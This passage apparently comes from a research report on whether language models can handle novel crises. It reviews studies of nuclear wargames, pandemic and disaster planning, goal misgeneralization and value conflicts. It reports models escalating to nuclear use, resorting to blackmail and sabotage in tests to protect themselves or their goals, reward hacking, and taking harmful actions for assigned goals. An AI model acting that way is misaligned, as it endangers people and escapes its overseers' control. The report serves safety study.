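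Records of human crises are also much thinner than weather records. ERA5 describes the whole atmosphere over several decades, including many ordinary days that show how wind, heat and moisture affect one another. Nobody has comparable data on how officials, hospitals and frightened families affect one another. People's behavior stays fairly regular even in catastrophes, so experience from one city can still be useful in another. But if a government suspends its usual laws during a crisis, and a model has learned only how that government normally works, there are no equations to use instead.

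## How do language models perform in simulated crises?

Researchers test language models in simulated crises because nobody can rerun a real war or epidemic with an AI adviser. Five studies from 2026 cover nuclear confrontations, travel policy during a pandemic, and the technical work of analyzing and responding to disasters. These studies bear more directly on this report's question than number puzzles or weather forecasts do, but each lacks something a decisive test would need.

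### Nuclear crises played as games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, three of which matched a model against a copy of itself. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the simulator occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

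Each player had to combine military planning, bargaining and forecasts of the opponent's moves. Payne measured the forecasts separately by comparing them with what the opponent actually did. On his scale, major conventional operations score 80, nuclear posturing 175, the use of tactical nuclear weapons 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne calls the models generally accurate, but an error of 85 points is almost the difference between a conventional offensive and nuclear posturing. No people played the game, so there are no human forecasts for comparison.

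The models' forecasts could fail badly as a deadline approached. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 percent of those with one, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 percent. In one 12-turn game against GPT-5.2, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

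This looks like a failure to account for how the time left changes what an opponent's restraint predicts. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effects of other differences between the scenarios.

Even perfect forecasts would not show that a model makes good decisions. Payne's win rates measure only which side came out ahead, not how it did so. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling, though one slowly lost territory. When Claude played itself, one side had launched an expanded nuclear campaign by turn 5, and the game was over by turn 7. Most people would rather live in the world of the GPT-5.2 game.

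In 95 percent of the tournament's games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves.

### The same decisions as single questions

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for one recommendation in each of 151 short scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers were to threaten or use nuclear force. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended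 nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

That seems hard to reconcile with Payne's results, especially since GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In his tournament, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of its games. Repetition explains part of the difference. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a player with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. Deadlines probably explain much of the rest, because GPT-5.2 reached that level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. An official who had seen only the model's answers to single questions would have badly underestimated how far it could escalate in a long confrontation.

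The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences between the countries' strategies.

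Jensen and colleagues say that their scenarios have no correct answers and that the study has no human answers to compare with the models'. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive. But aggression is not always a mistake, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models or the experts made better decisions.

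Multiple-choice tests also miss some of a model's ability to combine familiar skills. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models that chose it usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, proposing, for example, diplomacy backed by pressure. A real adviser would have to do the same, but the main test doesn't score it.

### Language models as pandemic planners

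In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) assigned a language model to each of several US states. They fitted an epidemic simulator to the spread of COVID-19 from April to December 2020, then replayed those months with the models controlling travel between states. Each model had to interpret infection figures, estimate how many infected travelers would arrive and coordinate with the models advising other states.

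In the main experiment, which covered five states, the models could not reduce total travel, only change its timing by dividing each six-week total unevenly among the weeks. In the simulation, this led to 25.7 percent fewer infections and 34.0 percent fewer deaths than the states' real policies. Travel rules based on expert experience helped less, and random changes in timing led to worse outcomes. With 20 states, the models' policies prevented up to 2.6 million simulated infections and 25,000 simulated deaths.

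These effects are very large for a change in when people travel, and they depend on the simulator. The equations give each state a fixed transmission rate, so people don't become more or less careful as infections rise and fall. The models couldn't require masks, close schools or distribute vaccines. The prompts also included historical figures for how many travelers would arrive over the coming weeks, which officials in 2020 would have had to forecast.

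The models had probably also read a good deal about the COVID-19 pandemic. The example prompt doesn't mention the disease or a date, but it names the state and gives its numbers of infections and deaths, so a model might recognize the situation and recall which states were about to have a surge. Shi and colleagues could have ruled this out by repeating the experiment with an invented epidemic in invented states. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of coordination, because none of the four policies came from models that couldn't communicate.

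In a second experiment, the models had trouble coordinating travel restrictions, even though their prompts described how one state's restriction could affect others. Each model could halve arrivals from one other state for two weeks, but the simulator sent the displaced travelers to states that had not imposed the same restriction. A restriction therefore worked well if every state imposed it, but if only some did, it could harm the rest. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas but rose by more than 10 percent in Arizona and Virginia. The models knew that travelers might go elsewhere, and they could communicate, yet in some rounds they didn't all restrict the same state. This is a failure of premise 3, because the models had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it together.

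### Where disaster workflows break

Disaster agencies also need to connect many specialized programs. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 14 models can plan the use of 26 tools, including programs that forecast rain, predict flood depth and assess damaged buildings from satellite images. Given a request in ordinary language, the model has to choose the tools, put them in order and specify which outputs each step uses from earlier steps. The 233 tasks need between one and nine steps. The benchmark compares each plan with a reference plan instead of running it, and a plan fails if a single detail is wrong.

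Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 73.4 percent of its plans correct under its best planning method. Simple programs that chose tools without a language model got no plans right. But Gemini's accuracy fell from nearly perfect on one-step tasks to between 53 and 61 percent on four-step tasks. If all steps were equally hard and mistakes were independent, Gemini would have got only 85 to 88 percent of the individual steps right. Judging by one-step accuracy would therefore overestimate performance on longer plans, much as judging by accuracy on atomic tasks did in the training experiments described earlier. The comparison is rough because the longer tasks may also use harder tools.

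Chen and colleagues recorded the first mistake in each failed plan, because later mistakes often follow from it. Under four of the five planning methods, a little over half of the first mistakes involved a wrong or misplaced tool. Many tools are similar, such as one that finds objects in fog and another that finds them in poor light. Another 29 to 35 percent were mistakes in the inputs and outputs that connect the steps. Under the fifth method, which searches through many partial plans, input and output mistakes made up half.

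Passing information between steps is thus a separate source of failure. When it wrote its plans directly, Llama-3.3-70B chose the right sequence of tools for 61 percent of the tasks, but only 39 percent of its plans were correct in every detail. In the flooded city, a comparable mistake would be to run the right infection model but give it the number of shelters instead of the number of people per room.

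Some of these mistakes have little to do with understanding disasters. When Chen and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to write out its reasoning before its plan, its score fell from 58 to 36 percent, and most of its first mistakes were in inputs and outputs. They traced the drop to a conflict between free-form reasoning and the plan's strict format.

### Choosing a method that is valid for the hazard

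Software can prevent many of these errors. *HazardWeaver* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that helps a model choose among scientific methods for analyzing a hazard. For example, researchers can estimate the extent of a flood with physical equations or with a learned model, and each method is valid only under certain conditions. The harness collects those conditions from the scientific literature and records what data each tool accepts and produces. The model may choose only methods that are valid under the current conditions and compatible with the available data, and the harness checks both again after every step.

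Zhu and colleagues tested the harness on 141 tasks. An answer counted only if the result was correct and the method was valid when the model chose it, or if the model was right to give up. With Llama-3.3-70B, the harness scored 89.4 percent. The best of ten other agent designs scored 41.1 percent using the same model and catalog of methods.

The harness scored 91.1 percent on tasks with one hazard and 86.3 percent on tasks with several, such as a landslide triggered by an earthquake. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance. Rechecking the methods was especially useful when conditions changed during the analysis. On 40 tasks where conditions could change, rechecking raised Llama's score from 15 to 90 percent.

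Much of this success came from knowledge that the researchers had put into the harness. On tasks with several valid methods, the score fell from 93.8 percent to 45.8 percent without the scientific conditions and to 47.9 percent without the checks on data types. This is encouraging for known hazards, because a fairly old model can do complicated analysis if somebody has written down how the parts fit together, but it is less helpful for hazards that lack such instructions. The grading may also favor the harness, since the benchmark uses the same kinds of checks to determine whether a method is valid, although the model can't see the benchmark's answers. The tasks also end with an analysis of the hazard, so they don't include deciding whom to evacuate or persuading a town to accept evacuees.

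### What a decisive test would need

To test substitution properly, researchers would have to measure each skill alone and then in combination, on a crisis the model can't have read about. Without the separate measurements, a failure might mean the model lacked one of the skills. If the crisis is familiar, a success might come from memory.

| Study | Skills measured separately | What models may already know | Compared with |
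|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Forecasts of the opponent's moves | Cold War history and strategy | Other models |
| Jensen and colleagues | None | Research on past nuclear crises | Other models |
| Shi and colleagues | None | The COVID-19 pandemic in the same states | Real policies, expert rules and random choices |
| Chen and colleagues | One-step plans | Published descriptions of the tools | Other models and simple programs |
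| Zhu and colleagues | Analysis of single hazards | Published data on real events | Other agent designs |

Zhu and colleagues come closest to isolating an interaction between hazards. Their benchmark includes matched tasks that differ only in one hazard that affects another, so they can check whether the model's analysis changes as it should. But they can do this only for physical interactions already in the benchmark, and their multi-hazard tasks are not combinations of their single-hazard ones.

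Most of the models in these five studies are also older than the ones that now solve most ARC-AGI-3 games, so a new study would be worthwhile even if these five had been perfect. It could go as follows.

1. Researchers write a simulator of an invented city, with its own river, disease and neighboring towns, and choose the important numbers at random after the model's training has ended. The physics and biology stay realistic, so general knowledge still helps but the model can't remember what happened.
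2. They test the parts. The model plans an evacuation without an epidemic, estimates the spread of the disease without a flood, and bargains with a town over an ordinary request. These tests have to include the conditions that the full crisis will produce. For instance, the model should estimate infections in crowded rooms as well as in homes.
3. They run the full crisis, with every task at once and a two-day deadline.
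4. They run it again with the interaction switched off. The workload and deadline stay the same, but now the disease spreads through mosquitoes that are equally common in homes and shelters, so crowding makes no difference.
5. They give both versions to human teams with the same information and the same deadline. In some teams, the specialists work separately and put their plans together at the end. In others, they can talk throughout.

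The invented flood described earlier shows why both versions are needed. Suppose the disease kills 10 percent of the people it infects and, without the effect of crowding, infects 5 percent of people wherever they are.

| Plan | Deaths if crowding spreads the disease | Deaths if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves to shelters | 400 | 50 |
| Everyone stays at home | 250 | 250 |

A model that always recommends evacuation makes the better choice in the second version but causes 150 unnecessary deaths in the first. A model that has only learned to warn against crowded shelters seems to show good judgment in the first version but causes 200 unnecessary deaths in the second. To do well in both, a model has to work out whether crowding matters in each. Researchers should count only the deaths beyond those under the best available plan, because even under that plan 250 people die in the first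 version and 50 in the second.

If a model did well on the separate parts but badly on the whole crisis even with the interaction off, it would have trouble managing several tasks at once. If it did badly only with the interaction on, the critics' objection would have some support. The defenders would have a strong case if the model did about equally well in both versions, over many invented crises, and matched the specialists who could talk to one another. Researchers would need to run each crisis several times, because the models in Jensen and colleagues' study often changed their answers.

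The researchers should also vary how the model can learn about the interaction. In one version, a document could state that crowding spreads the disease. In another, the documents could state only that the disease passes through the air between people in the same room, leaving the model to infer the danger of crowding. In a third, only reports that arrive during the crisis would reveal the danger, as with the nurse who notices strange deaths after the contaminated flood. For this version, the researchers would count how many people the model sends into danger before it changes the plan. Poor results in only the third version would suggest that models can combine what they know but are slow to notice dangers they haven't been told about.

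The simulator would still contain only interactions that somebody had thought of. Having several groups write crises without seeing one another's work would make the set depend less on one group's imagination. The reactions of frightened residents and reluctant mayors would be harder to get right, because the simulator's designers would have to assume them. People could play some of these roles, as they do in emergency exercises, but the experiment would then be slower and more expensive to repeat.

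## Does a model that assembles the right skills also keep the right aims?

A model could combine its skills well in a crisis and still use them for the wrong purpose. Payne's simulated leaders, for example, forecast their opponents fairly well but escalated anyway. A flood adviser might use logistics and epidemiology expertly to fill the shelters as fast as possible, when the city wanted as few deaths as possible. In an ordinary flood nobody would notice the difference, because filling shelters quickly saves lives.

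### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of this problem, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021), uses the video game CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers used RL to train an agent to play the game, and the only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

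The researchers define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent scores badly in a new environment because, though still capable, it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The reward here was correct, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same points on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. When they made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran through it every one of the 114 times it got there.

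A test score can make this look like partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5 percent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies giving such levels more weight by concentrating training on those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. So a few cases where the intended goal and its substitute call for different actions may be enough, but a simulator in which fast evacuation always saves the most lives would contain no such cases.

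*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition beyond RL. They say a model misgeneralizes its goal if it has the abilities to achieve the intended goal in a new setting, but its behavior fits some other goal. They count a model as having an ability if a small adjustment, such as a better prompt, would bring it out. This suggests testing a flood adviser that recommends crowded shelters by adding "minimize total deaths, including from disease" to its prompt. If it then produces a good plan, it already had the skills.

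In one of their examples, an agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes it destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Agents that trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem. An adviser that learned only from the first days of emergencies might similarly keep restrictions in place after the danger has passed.

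### The same ambiguity in language models

Shah and colleagues also gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples of sums with two unknown values. In each example, the model had to ask the user for the values before working out the sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it replied, "What's 6?"

More recent experiments build the ambiguity into training. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to choose answers by their position.

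In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn different values from the same examples, depending on how those examples were explained to it beforehand. They trained two copies of a model on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this training, one copy had read documents attributing the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents attributing them to a liking for American things. The conversations fit both explanations. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

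### When rules learned separately conflict

A crisis can also create conflicts between rules that rarely conflict in ordinary life. Suppose a model has learned to protect patients' privacy, to follow the instructions of whoever owns the data, and to save lives. On a normal day, a doctor can do all three. If the training set contains no conflicts between these rules, it fits all six possible rankings of them equally well, just as CoinRun's training levels fitted both "get the coin" and "go right."

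In the flooded city, the clinics know who has tested positive, but the health department owns the records and has a standing order not to release them. With the invented numbers used earlier, moving all 10,000 people into shared shelters leads to 4,000 infections, or 400 deaths if the disease kills 10 percent of those infected. Suppose that housing the known cases in a separate building would cut this to 1,500 infections and 150 deaths.

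| Rule that comes first | What the model does with the test results |
|---|---|
| Protect privacy | Fills the shelters without using them |
| Follow the owner's instructions | Asks the health department for permission and waits |
| Save lives | Gives the names to every shelter manager |

The choice about the records also affects whether to evacuate. If everyone stays at home, 250 people die, compared with 400 if they evacuate without anyone using the records and 150 if they evacuate with somebody using them. So evacuation is the right plan only if somebody uses the records. A model that puts privacy first and treats evacuation as a separate question would get both decisions wrong.

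A skilled model might avoid much of the conflict by having the health department assign every household to a shelter and give the bus drivers only a building number. People would still guess what the separate building was for, but far fewer would see a list of names. Being good at combining skills can therefore help a model keep to its aims, because a better planner finds more plans that satisfy several rules at once. It doesn't help when no such plan exists, for instance because the department's offices are flooded and nobody there can answer.

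Developers can't train on every conflict between rules either, because which rule should yield depends on the situation. Most people would release a test result to prevent a hundred deaths but not to save a shelter manager ten minutes, and they might also care whether the police could see the list. Ten rules make only 45 pairs, but settling each pair once would fix a strict ranking, which most people don't want. Training would have to cover these other facts too, so the number of cases grows as it did with combinations of hazards.

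### How current models settle conflicts

Researchers have directly asked models to choose between values. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), models consistently put safety above human autonomy and transparency, and mostly put privacy above performance. When fairness conflicted with privacy, the Gemini Flash models and phi-4 gave no clear preference in more than half of their answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested 12 leading models on more than 300,000 conflicts between values. It traces some of their inconsistent behavior to contradictory principles and ambiguous passages in the specifications, the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave.

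Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether the values in a conflict interact. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms. For each of the 252 pairs, they asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct whether it would do the harm or give up the goal. Separately, they had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity.

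A simple formula, in which a goal's importance makes the harmful choice more likely and the harm's severity makes it less likely, explained 56 percent of the variation in the model's choices on pairs withheld from the fit. Adding an interaction between the two scores raised this only to 59 percent. Estimating a separate effect for each goal and harm, still without interactions, raised it to 81 percent. So this model's choices in new pairings depended largely on how it weighed each goal and harm separately, which is some support for the idea that values combine. The result concerns one fairly old model, and predictable choices aren't necessarily good. Each conflict also involved only one goal and one harm, whereas the shelter decision involves three rules.

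The model's choices depended heavily on how Jaipersaud and Creager presented the conflict. In 94 of the pairs, retold as short stories, the model chose the harmful action in 48 percent of its answers when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 74 percent when it had to call a software tool. When it had to find the relevant facts in a mailbox and work out the conflict for itself, the rate was 3 percent, but in 84 percent of these runs it never resolved the conflict either way. A city that tested its adviser like this could conclude that the model had handled the dilemma well when it had not found the dilemma at all.

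### Do principles carry over to new situations?

Defenders of substitution can argue that understanding the purpose of a rule matters more than having a rule for every case. People rarely need a ruling on each new conflict over privacy, for example, because they know what privacy is for and can tell when an exception would serve the same purpose. Language models are trained on a vast amount of writing about what people value and regret, so a model that understands an unfamiliar crisis well enough to plan for it might also understand what the people in it would want.

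Several experiments support this view. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from resorting to blackmail and sabotage in fictional tests where such acts would protect the model or its assigned goal. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining very similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of practice on the temptations, although the conversations looked much less like the test.

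A model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still misbehave in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training included the newer methods.

Models also seem less likely to twist rules when given the reasons for them. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. With only the rules, one model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harm in 20 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent with the subrules and 2 percent with the explanations. Explanations could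 matter more than the number of rules in an emergency, when almost any measure can be described as saving lives.

OpenAI reports similar transfer from RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues devoted 5 percent of a model's RL training to conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm. The model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independently built tests and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When the added conversations concerned only health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) also found transfer in *Constitutional adapters*. They trained small add-ons for models on texts about a set of principles, and the add-ons made the models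 better at resisting harmful requests, though the training included no such requests.

A city could also write its own emergency principles into the prompt. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about principles they have not seen before. It reports fewer serious violations, including in medicine and finance, which the training did not cover.

None of these experiments put a model in a situation as unfamiliar as an unprecedented crisis, and developers ran the two largest on their own models. Good training may also have less effect in situations less like its training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies how training on narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave elsewhere. The effect was weaker on prompts that the original model had represented as less similar to the training data. If good training works the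 same way, which that research did not test, it would have the least influence in the least familiar crises.

A model can also understand what people want without acting on it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following it, although it could observe the penalties it received. A language model would probably notice the problem, but it may still fail to act on what it understands. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, even after training meant to teach them Claude's values.

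### The same mistake in many places

If one adviser ranks the rules badly, another official or system may catch the mistake, but this is less likely when many advisers learned from similar data. Suppose the evacuation planner, the hospital scheduler and the customs office use three different models, each wrong in 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 percent of cases. If half of each model's errors come from a gap that all three share, they fail together in about 5 percent of cases, or fifty times as often. A cascade like Christiano's could therefore start even when the models are not copies of the same system.

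Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent on the second, compared with about 13 and 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so replacing weak advisers with strong ones may make their remaining mistakes more alike. Some of the agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong.

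These percentages also don't show how often two models are wrong together. If two models each fail ten questions, but have only two of those questions in common and give the same wrong answer to both, they agree on 100 percent of their joint errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which divides the number of matching wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. In this example, that gives 2 out of 18, or 11 percent.

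Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But if neighboring towns used models to decide which evacuees to admit, every town might turn away a family wrongly marked as an infection risk.

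Asking several models and taking the majority answer is a weak remedy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often favored a wrong one. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't help much either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory comparison on 46 questions, found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared a wrong answer, each gave it consistently.

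All of this concerns questions of fact, and models may differ more in their aims. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* found systematic differences in how models from different developers rank values. The scenarios that divided the models most also had 5 to 13 times as many violations of the written specifications. A city could therefore send officials every decision on which its models disagree. But if all the models learned about medical privacy from ordinary clinics, they might all leave the test results out of the shelter plan, and no disagreement would alert the officials.
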